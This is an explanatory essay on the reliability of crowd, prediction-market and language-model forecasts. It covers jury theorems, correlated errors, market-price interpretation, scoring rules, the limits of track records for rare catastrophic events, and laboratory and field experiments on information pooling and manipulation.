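Mathematical results about crowds and markets derive how accurate a combined answer should be from facts about the group, such as how often its members are right, how strongly their errors are correlated and what they can earn by trading. The results do not depend on anyone's reasons, and a user can sometimes check or estimate these facts without knowing why a price moved or why a poll came to 12%. But the conclusions hold only if the assumptions do, and the oldest result draws a very strong conclusion from assumptions that real groups hardly ever meet.

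### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered a group choosing by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of voting correctly, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

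Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that a secret ballot doesn't ensure it, because voters who never meet may still have read the same misleading report. When one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups" when members' competence varies with the evidence they share, provided that it is high more often than low. Suppose the shared evidence is helpful on 80% of questions, where each member is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other 20%, where each is right 30% of the time. One member alone is right on 62% of questions. An enormous crowd is right on 80%, and adding voters won't raise that figure, because the majority will still be wrong when the evidence is misleading. Forecasters of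 advanced AI mostly read the same benchmark results, papers and company statements, so agreement among a great many of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

Condorcet also assumed that all members of the group are equally competent. If each new member is less reliable than the last, a bigger group can do worse than a smaller one, which is an argument for small pools of superforecasters.

### The crowd-error identity

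Forecasts are usually numbers, not votes, and for numbers there is a result that requires no assumptions about the crowd at all:

crowd's squared error = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses

The crowd's guess is the mean, and the variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from that mean. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

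Suppose three people guess how many models a company will release next year, and the company releases eight.

| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Second person | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Third person | 15 | 49 | 25 |
| Average | 10 | 18 | 14 |

The mean guess of 10 is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, which equals 18 − 14.

Variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error. The Brier score is also a squared error, so on any question the mean of several probabilities never scores worse than those probabilities do on average. This is useful to someone who can't tell which forecaster is best. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the identity guarantees nothing more, so an individual can still beat the crowd, as the person who guessed 9 did in the example.

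A change in the variance of a crowd's guesses usually changes their average squared error too, so the identity does not imply that more disagreement makes a crowd more accurate, although people often read it that way. If the third person had guessed 27 instead of 15, the variance would have risen from 14 to 86, but the average squared error would have risen from 18 to 122, and the crowd's squared error from 4 to 36. The political theorist Hélène Landemore wrote that an extra unit of diversity reduces the crowd's error as much as an extra unit of ability does. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) calls this "mathematically incorrect" for that reason.

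Disagreement among forecasts is useful because a user can measure it before anyone knows the outcome. The average squared error of the individual forecasts is at least as large as their variance, so when they are widely scattered, they must be far from the outcome on average. Close agreement does not prove that forecasts are accurate, because forecasters who rely on the same source can all be wrong together, as Krogh and Vedelsby's networks could be.

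### Correlated errors

The identity describes one question after the fact. To predict how much a bigger crowd will help, one has to know how the members' errors are related. Page gives the expected squared error of the mean of n forecasts as

B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n

The expected squared error of a group's mean estimate depends on the members' average bias (B), the average variance of their errors (Var), and the average covariance (Cov), which measures how much their errors move together. Adding members shrinks only the variance term. If everyone's estimate is ten points too high, the mean will be too, however many people contribute.

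When there is no bias and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, the formula implies that n forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters of the same accuracy. As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Forecasters | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

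At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred forecasters provide as much information as about 3.3 independent ones, and the next nine hundred add almost nothing. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reached the same general conclusion, that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

Adding a different kind of forecaster is therefore usually better than adding more of the same kind. The eight runs that xAI's system averages all come from one model, so averaging reduces the random errors of single runs but keeps the errors the model learned in training. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, which researchers have measured.

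The same reasoning helps a user who has two conflicting authorities, such as a market and a language model. She can start from the market's probability and move part of the way towards the model's:

combined forecast = market + λ × (model − market)

A market's forecast can be combined with a language model's by taking a weighted average, where λ is the model's weight. If the market gives 70%, the model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* that the best λ depends on whether the model's disagreements with the market have tracked the market's errors. If the market has tended to be too high whenever the model was below it, λ should be positive, even if the model is the worse forecaster. If the disagreements were unrelated to the errors, λ should be zero.

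They tested this on 4,974 resolved questions, for which they had outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best of their four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the outside forecasts. Adding the models' forecasts to the outside forecasts still improved on the outside forecasts alone by 3.35%. The models' contribution fell by about half when they saw the outside forecast first, so a chatbot's second opinion is probably more useful if the user doesn't tell it the market price.

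Estimating λ requires a set of resolved questions that both sources have answered. If there isn't one, the user can take the plain average of the two answers, which by the crowd-error identity will score no worse than the two sources do on average.

### Why averages need pushing away from 50%

The Good Judgment Project moved its averages away from 50% because averaging wastes evidence. Suppose three forecasters start at 50%. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that favours the event by 7 to 3, so each says 70%, and the mean is 70%. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and arrive at 93%. If the three had all read the same article, 70% would be correct. In the project's extremizing formula, an exponent of a = 3 gives 93% and a = 1 gives 70%. The project used a = 1.5, which gives 78% and would suit forecasters whose evidence overlaps a good deal.

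Random error also pulls averages towards 50%. If the right probability for an event is 95%, a forecaster can be at most five points too high but up to ninety-five points too low.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, used the project's data to separate the ways in which combining forecasts improves accuracy. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Because it treats all disagreement as noise, it also averages away information that only one person had. Prediction markets and more complex formulas reduced noise, corrected bias and made better use of scattered information.

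Extremizing goes badly wrong if the forecasters did not start at 50%. Suppose three forecasters start from a base rate of 10%, and each moves to 30% after seeing a separate piece of evidence. Pooling their evidence gives 86%, but the project's formula with a = 1.5 would lower the mean from 30% to 22%. An organiser has to know where the forecasters started to combine their forecasts properly, and the project's forecasters did not routinely report this. Satopää and colleagues had to assume 50% for the one formula that required a starting point. Forecasters have no agreed base rate for a catastrophe caused by AI, so a panel's mean of 5% might need to go up or down, and an organiser can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

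### Who sets a market price

A poll's organiser can give more weight to good forecasters. Nobody does this in a market, and many traders bet on what they hope will happen. According to the marginal trader hypothesis, the price can still be accurate because it depends on a minority of traders who look for errors and trade on them. The hypothesis grew out of research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange for election contracts. If a candidate's fans push a contract worth 50 cents up to 60, a careful trader can sell at 60 and expect to gain 10 cents on each contract. She will keep selling until the price is back near 50, even if the fans outnumber her by a hundred to one.

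Researchers have tested the hypothesis on the records of individual traders, but an outsider can check some of its conditions more easily. The careful traders need enough money to absorb everyone else's orders, and the profit has to be worth the wait. Suppose a contract on an event ten years away costs 10 cents, and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. She can buy "no" for 90 cents and collect $1 in ten years. If the exchange pays no interest on her stake, she earns about 1% a year and would do better with a savings account. The price could stay at 10 cents even if everybody who had studied the question thought the event impossible.

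Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, showed that a market with perfectly informative prices has no stable state when research costs money. If prices contained everything that informed traders knew, anyone could learn it from the price for free. Nobody could then recover the cost of research, so nobody would do any, and prices would contain no information. But when nobody in a market has any information, somebody can profit by doing research.

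Their solution is that prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. In their model, traders can pay to learn something about an asset's return, while the supply of the asset varies at random. Traders who haven't paid see only the price, and they can't tell whether it is high because of good news or because supply is short, so informed traders keep enough of an advantage to cover their costs. Prices reveal more when information is cheaper or more precise, and when traders are more willing to take risks. Within limits, more random variation in supply leaves the price as informative as before, because research becomes more profitable and more traders do it.

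A rough check on any particular market is to compare what a trader could earn by correcting an error with the work needed to find it. If a trader who finds a 10-cent error can buy only 500 contracts before the price corrects itself, she earns at most $50 from her research. Few people would spend a month studying AI hardware for $50. An organiser can raise the reward by running an automated market maker, such as Hanson's, and accepting that it will lose money to well-informed traders.

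### What a price of 10 cents implies

Even in a market with plenty of money, the price may differ from traders' average belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objected that advocates of these markets had relied on Hayek's general argument without working out how prices relate to beliefs. He worked out the relationship for a simple case in which traders care only about expected profit, have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and are each too small to move the price. Such a trader puts her whole budget on "yes" if her probability is above the price and on "no" if it is below.

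If a "yes" contract costs 10 cents, a dollar buys ten "yes" contracts or about 1.1 "no" contracts. The exchange issues the two kinds in equal numbers, so the market balances when 10% of the money is on "yes" and 90% on "no". The price therefore shows only that a tenth of the traders think the event is more than 10% likely. The mean belief is about 1% if that tenth are barely above 10% and everyone else is at zero, and about 19% if that tenth are certain and everyone else is just below 10%. In general, a price of p is compatible with any mean belief between p² and 2p − p².

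| Price | Lowest mean belief | Highest mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 10 cents | 1% | 19% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 90 cents | 81% | 99% |

Manski considers prices near $0 and $1 very informative, because the range of possible mean beliefs is narrow there. But for rare disasters, the ratio between the price and the mean belief matters more than the difference. At a price of 2 cents, the mean belief could be as low as 0.04%, a fiftieth of the price, and a risk that small may call for quite different precautions from a 2% risk.

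Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people who dislike risk don't bet everything on a small advantage. They considered traders with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The number of contracts such a trader buys is

wealth × (belief − price) / (price × (1 − price))

When contracts are priced at 10 cents, a trader who has $1,000 and believes the probability is 15% buys about 556 of them for $56 under this formula, whereas Manski's trader would spend the whole $1,000. When all traders follow the formula, purchases and sales balance if the price equals their mean belief, weighted by wealth.

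Other attitudes to risk made little difference in their simulations. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief, although the gap was larger for traders like Manski's. They also examined a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which cost 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 election. Polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions they tried, these two figures implied a mean belief of between 54% and 59% that he would win.

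Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a worst case, and they are probably right about ordinary election markets. But they concede that a price is a less reliable guide when it is close to $0 or $1, when beliefs are widely spread, or when something limits trading. A contract on an AI catastrophe could easily meet all three conditions.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied more bluntly that nobody had claimed the price was the mean belief, only that it predicts events well, and that Manski had offered nothing that predicts them better. This is fair, since a user wants a probability that matches events, not a survey of traders. The mean belief could even be the wrong target. If traders hold separate pieces of evidence, the mean of their beliefs will be too close to 50%, like the mean of the three forecasters who each said 70%. Traders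 who learn from each other's orders can push the price further from 50%, which may be one reason markets used scattered information better than averages did in Satopää and colleagues' data.

### What training on text rewards

A language model has no money at stake, but its training uses a scoring rule. At each point in the training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It is then penalised by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. This rule is strictly proper, so the model's expected score is best when its probabilities match the true frequencies.

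Suppose the next word after a certain kind of sentence is "rain" 30% of the time and "sun" 70%. The model's average penalty is 0.61 if it gives "rain" a probability of 30%, 0.69 at 50%, and 0.76 at 10%. Training reduces the penalty, so it moves the model towards 30%. This argument works even if nobody knows how the model computes the 30%. If words given 30% came up only 20% of the time, a simple adjustment would lower the penalty, and a flexible model would probably learn it with long training.

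The argument shows only that the model should be calibrated about words in text like its training text. Text is a skewed sample of events, because newspapers report plane crashes and not safe landings, and the world may change after the training text ends. The model's internal probabilities also differ from the ones it writes down. A written forecast such as "7%" is itself text, so a perfect predictor of text would write "7%" as often as the people who write such answers do, whether or not those people forecast well.

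Further training on human preferences weakens the argument again, because it replaces the scoring rule with people's ratings. Raters judge a forecast when they read it, which may be years before the outcome. They may prefer a confident tone, a cautious one, or agreement with their own opinion, and none of these preferences rewards the model for giving the right probability. This training can therefore undo the model's earlier calibration.

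Developers can instead train a model on resolved questions and use the Brier score as the reward. This scores the model's forecasts against the events themselves, but only for questions that resolve soon enough to train on.

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, apply proper scoring to groups of models. Each model submits a probability and a wager, which determines the probability's weight in the combined forecast. They prove that a model maximises its expected payout by reporting its actual estimate, whatever the others do, and that its best wager is proportional to its expected advantage over them. The mechanism removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. A model that overestimates its advantage will wager too much, and its error will count for more in the combined forecast.

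## How much a track record can prove when stakes are high

A track record is a sample of an aggregator's performance. Someone who relies on an aggregator because it did well on 500 resolved questions is generalizing from those questions to the next one, as a pollster generalizes from 500 voters to the electorate. This works if the new question comes from the same population as the scored ones and there are enough scored questions to reveal errors large enough to matter.

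### Whether the new question belongs with the old ones

Lange's domain-mismatch condition rests on the same assumption, since an average describes only the population sampled. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tabulated 6,402 ForecastBench questions. Of these, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and asked about increases in violence in particular places. About half the questions from the prediction market Polymarket were about sport. A good average on this mixture is therefore largely evidence of skill at forecasting conflict statistics.

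The questions may also depend on each other. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster who, in September 2024, answers many questions about American politics in 2025. Most of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. A careful forecaster averages over the two possible winners, while a reckless one picks a winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. If both candidates are equally likely to win, the reckless forecaster has an even chance of an excellent score. When dozens of systems compete, the one at the top may well have picked a winner and been lucky. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that the ranking doesn't depend on a single election.

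### Why average scores miss errors on rare events

Suppose a source gives a 1% probability to events that happen 3% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.0295, compared with 0.0291 if it had given 3%. The difference of 0.0004 is the square of the two-point error, so a source that gives 50% when the right answer is 52% gets the same penalty. That error would change few decisions, but the first source has understated a risk by a factor of three.

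Paleka and colleagues show how a ranking can undervalue skill at predicting rare events. Their hypothetical test has 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time, and lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, and scores about 0.125. Another has no skill on the rare events but cuts the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.1 overall. The second forecaster ranks higher, although someone worried about disasters would much rather have the first.

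The Brier score can reward a forecaster for ignoring a risk. If an event has a 10% chance, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than a forecast of 25%, as *The problem with the Brier score* points out. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) give the general rule in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. For any event less likely than not, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true probability.

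The logarithmic score, the rule used in training language models, treats these errors differently. It penalizes saying 1% instead of 3% about 16 times as much as saying 50% instead of 52%, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for an event that happens. But one or two surprises can dominate the average score. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting both scores along with calibration.

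### How many questions it takes

A better scoring rule can't add information that the outcomes don't contain. Serafini and colleagues show that when a forecaster gives every case the same probability, the only information in the record is the number of events that happened.

So a user who wants to know whether a source's 1% should have been 3% has to count events. Suppose she will accept a 5% chance of wrongly faulting an accurate source, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose events happen three times as often as it said. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions she needs is

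n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − p)]²

where p is the stated probability and q the true one. For 1% and 3% this gives 236. The approximation is a little optimistic when events are this rare, and an exact calculation shows that 236 questions would catch the error only 71% of the time. With 262 questions, and a rule of faulting the source if six or more events happen, the two chances come out almost exactly at 5% and 80%.

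| Stated probability | True probability | Expected Brier cost | Questions needed (approximation) | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.04 | 20 | 6 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | 236 | 7 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.000004 | 2,402 | 7 |

In each row the user has to wait for six or seven events, which takes longer the rarer they are. If the event is a global catastrophe, there may be nobody left to score the forecast after the first one.

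Dependence between questions makes this worse. The formula for correlated forecasters in the theory of crowds also applies to correlated outcomes. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of only 0.01, 262 questions are worth about 73 independent ones, and no number of questions is worth more than 100. The user could then never reach the 262 independent questions she needs.

### A record with no events

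Often a track record contains no instances of the event in question. If the event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 trials, that chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so after 300 trials without an event, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

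If a source gave a 0.1% chance to each of 300 events and none happened, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the true risk at about 1%, ten times the stated figure. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such forecasts, again with no events.

However, the bound is not a good estimate of the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. Winkler and colleagues instead used a prior based on the old agent's risk, which gave a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After updating on the 167 patients, they estimated the next patient's risk at 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%.

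They also show that using a cautious upper bound for a test's error rate can make an illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate was at the upper bound given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%.

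Winkler and colleagues are right that a decision should use all the available information. But when a record contains no events, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption. Radiologists could base that assumption on experience with the old contrast agent, while people who forecast AI catastrophes don't agree on any comparable starting point.

### Software that must almost never fail

Safety engineers encountered this limit decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this standard would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing that failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

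One of the two shortcuts Butler and Finelli examined is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one program, fixing six bugs cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, shared failures could be a thousand times as common as independence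 implies, and a century of testing would probably still not produce one. Likewise, if a market, a poll and a language model all put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, the chance that all three are badly wrong is not the product of their separate chances of being badly wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that testing, extrapolation, redundancy and good engineering practice each become insufficient evidence as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement. People can then either not use the system or openly accept a higher risk.

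In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what evidence can establish, which depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulation and the program that marked its results could be trusted. Backtesting, which scores a forecaster on questions whose outcomes are already known to others, has a similar drawback. It supplies thousands of questions quickly, but users then have to ask whether the forecaster had seen the answers.

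Engineers can also appeal to the possibility that a very simple program might contain no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear safety system that an assessor is 70% sure is free of faults. It proves that, given that starting confidence, further failure-free tests cannot undermine the assessor's confidence, even if the tests may be correlated. No forecaster of wars or technology could claim to be free of faults in this sense.

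Staged deployment is easier to copy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how developers of self-driving cars can limit the risk at first and extend the cars' use as evidence of safe driving builds up. A company could likewise let an aggregator guide small purchasing decisions before large ones. But this approach doesn't work for a single decision about a catastrophe, because there is no earlier, lower-stakes version to learn from.

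### Choosing between rival sources

An airline can ground a plane if nobody can certify its software, but someone deciding AI policy still needs a probability, and if she rejects every forecast, she is left with her own hunch. She needs to know which available source is best, and track records can help her judge that long before they can certify any source.

Suppose source A assigns a 3% probability to each of 100 events and source B assigns 1%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in A's favour by 3, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.98. The record therefore favours A by 3.7 to 1 if three events happen, and B by nearly 8 to 1 if none do. Neither result would satisfy an aviation regulator, but either is a reason to prefer one source when someone has to choose between them today.

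For much rarer events, even comparing two forecasts is often inconclusive. Serafini and colleagues compared an earthquake forecast of 0.1% with one a third as large, over 10,000 cases, and checked whether a confidence interval showed which had the better expected Brier score. The result was inconclusive 79% of the time if 0.1% was correct, and 85% of the time if the smaller figure was correct.

A user could instead compare the sources on ordinary questions, where outcomes are plentiful, and assume that the better one is also better at rare events. Butler and Finelli warn against a similar assumption in engineering, because a method that estimates reliability well for moderately reliable software may do worse than its rivals on extremely reliable software, and no experiment can show whether it does. Telling a 60% chance from a 40% chance may also be a different skill from telling 1% from 0.1%.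 A better record on ordinary questions is therefore a reason to start with that source's figure for a rare event, but only weak evidence that the figure is accurate.

### How accurate the answer has to be

The accuracy a user needs depends on what she will do with the answer. If a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Suppose a company can delay the release of an AI model for a month of security testing that costs $2 million. If the model has a serious flaw, the tests will find it and prevent a $100 million loss. The testing is worth doing if the probability of a serious flaw is above 2%.

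Suppose an aggregator puts the chance of a flaw at 20%. The company should run the tests even if the real chance is only 4%. The decision would change only if the aggregator were wrong by a factor of ten, and about 20 resolved questions of the same kind are enough to tell 20% from 2%.

Now suppose the aggregator's estimate is 1%. The company should skip the tests if that is right, but if the real chance is 3%, skipping them costs it $1 million on average (3% of $100 million, less the $2 million saved). Telling 1% from 3% takes a track record of about 262 questions. Without one, the company needs other evidence, such as a smaller and cheaper test.

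Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 leaves the threshold at 2%, but the same mistake then costs $1 billion. The ratio of cost to loss determines the probability around which accuracy matters, and higher stakes justify spending more on accuracy.

If the possible loss is enormous, a precaution may be worth taking against a risk so small that no track record could rule it out. Suppose the precaution is justified for any risk above one in a million, and an aggregator estimates the risk at one in ten million. The user is 99% sure that the aggregator's method is sound, and would put the risk at one in a thousand if it weren't. Her overall probability is then about one in 100,000, which is ten times the threshold. Nearly all of it comes from her 1% doubt about the method, so an even lower forecast would barely reduce it. But she needs evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure. Otherwise, people could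 justify any cheap precaution by imagining a disaster that the forecasters had missed.

### Who decides what is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

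Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. The harm from being wrong about whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys. The same probability can serve both decisions, each with its own threshold. Aggregators fit Jeffrey's proposal well because they give a number to users who may have very different things at stake.

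Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 1%, and so has to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. This overstates the problem for a single forecast, because a forecaster can give her best estimate without claiming that it has passed any test, but it is a good argument about certifying a source. The test with 262 questions has a 5% chance of failing an accurate source and a 20% chance of passing one that understates a risk by a factor of three. Choosing those percentages, which are conventional, treats failing an accurate source as the worse mistake. If the events are catastrophes, most people would say it is worse to pass a source that understates the risk. Cutting the chance of that mistake to 5% as well would take about 490 questions, by the same approximation that gave 236.

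## Experiments that disturb crowds, markets and models

A track record shows how an aggregator performed on the inputs it happened to receive. An experimenter can choose the inputs, and so knows things that users of a live forecast don't, such as what the traders collectively knew or which trade carried no information. Experiments can therefore reveal errors too small to detect in a track record, even when nobody understands the mechanism.

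### Whether prices reveal scattered clues

Hayek's idea that prices combine scattered knowledge is hard to test in an ordinary market, because nobody can list what the traders know. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1983) controlled what each trader knew. They ran eleven markets, each with eight or twelve students, at two American universities and an Indian business school. The students traded securities whose payments depended on which of three outcomes had occurred. Half of them received a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong outcomes, and the other half received a clue that ruled out the other, so identifying the correct outcome required both clues.

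In one market the possible payments were 50, 240 and 490 francs (a laboratory currency), all equally likely. Suppose the payment is going to be 50. Traders who know that it isn't 240 expect 270 on average, and those who know that it isn't 490 expect 145. If everyone uses only their own clue, the first group bids the price up to about 270. But traders can also learn from the bids. Anyone who had been told "not 50" would expect 365 and pay more than 270. If nobody offers that much, nobody has that clue, so the payment must be 50.

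| Actual payment | Price if the market pools the clues | Price if traders use only their own clues |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 270 |
| 240 | 240 | 365 |
| 490 | 490 | 365 |

Prices came close to the pooled value when a single security paid every holder the same amount. They also came close when payments differed between traders but each outcome had its own contract. Prices did not reflect the traders' combined clues when a single security paid different traders different amounts. Plott and Sunder suspected that traders need some way to tell why others are buying. When payments differ, a high bid may come from someone with good news or from someone to whom the security pays more.

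The successes came from only five markets. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, 2019) repeated those five in a preregistered experiment with 144 students and four times as much data, but did not reproduce the main result. One contract should have cost 230 francs whenever a certain outcome had occurred. The last time it occurred, the average price was 215 in the original experiment and 98 in the replication. Over all the sessions, prices were closer to what the traders' separate clues implied than to what those clues implied when pooled.

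The same team then ran markets that combined the two helpful features, with a contract for each outcome that paid every holder the same amount. Prices in these markets did pool the clues reliably, as Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2022) report in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* This is encouraging because many real prediction markets have both features. But some people buy contracts as insurance or to support a candidate, so other traders again have to guess whether a purchase reflects news.

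The laboratory clues also settled the answer completely when pooled. Corgnet and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth in which the pooled clues still left some uncertainty, and prices did not reflect the combined information. Forecasts about advanced AI are much more like that case, because even if everyone pooled what they know about the subject, they would still not know what will happen in 2040.

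### Traders who want to move the price

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some of the traders in a similar laboratory market to push the price up. Prices were no less accurate than in markets without manipulators, because the other traders allowed for the inflated bids by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. However, Corgnet and colleagues list this among the experiments that found substantial mispricing, so the manipulators apparently did little harm to prices that were already inaccurate.

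Manipulation matters to users if it misleads the people who read the price. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea and Porter (2008) asked outsiders to forecast the value of an asset from its price alone, and gave some traders a stake in the outsiders' forecasts. These traders tried to move the price, but there was no evidence that they made the forecasts worse. Distrust can also do damage. In Choo, Kaplan and Zultan's *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (2021), managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on prices and chose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

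In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) report a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people trade a play currency that they could at the time convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to one of three groups. They bought "yes" in the first group until the price rose by five percentage points, bought "no" in the second until it fell by five, and placed no bets in the third. The bets contained no information, so any lasting price gap between the first two groups came from the bets themselves.

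| Time since the bet | Gap between "yes" and "no" markets |
|---|---|
| None | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Two months after a meaningless bet on a Manifold market, the price was still, on average, nearly three percentage points from where it would otherwise have been. Scoring the markets would barely have revealed this, because a three-point error adds only about 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. Manifold's prices are well calibrated overall, so a user who checked the site's record would have found it good but had no way to tell which prices such bets had distorted.

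According to the marginal trader hypothesis, careful traders should have spotted the error and corrected it by trading. Rasooly and Rozzi give two reasons why they might not have. The first is that traders may be averse to risk. In a simulation, an outsider pushed the price from 50% to 55% in a market of eleven risk-averse traders with equal wealth and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Because of their risk aversion, the price fell back only about 40% of the way, however long they had to adjust. It fell back further with more traders. The second reason is that traders may treat the price as evidence and move their own beliefs towards it. The more they do so, the more of the push remains, and in the extreme case all of it remains.

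It is still reasonable for traders to learn from the price, because if they reversed every unexplained move, they would also reverse the ones that carry news. Suppose half of all five-point moves come from informed traders and should be permanent, while the other half carry no information. Traders who can't tell the two kinds apart do best, on average, to let half of each move stand. On Manifold, 56% of the gap was left after 60 days, which would be about right if slightly more than half of such moves were informed, but nobody knows the real share.

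Markets with at least the median number of traders undid 33% of the gap within a week, compared with 17% for the rest. Markets whose question was also on Metaculus, a forecasting site that gave traders a second estimate to compare, undid 47%, compared with 23% for the others, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). The result for trader numbers agrees with a finding by Tiwari and colleagues, whose language models made larger corrections to the forecasts of small markets and crowds than to those of large ones. It is therefore worth counting the traders and looking for an independent estimate of the same event before relying on a price.

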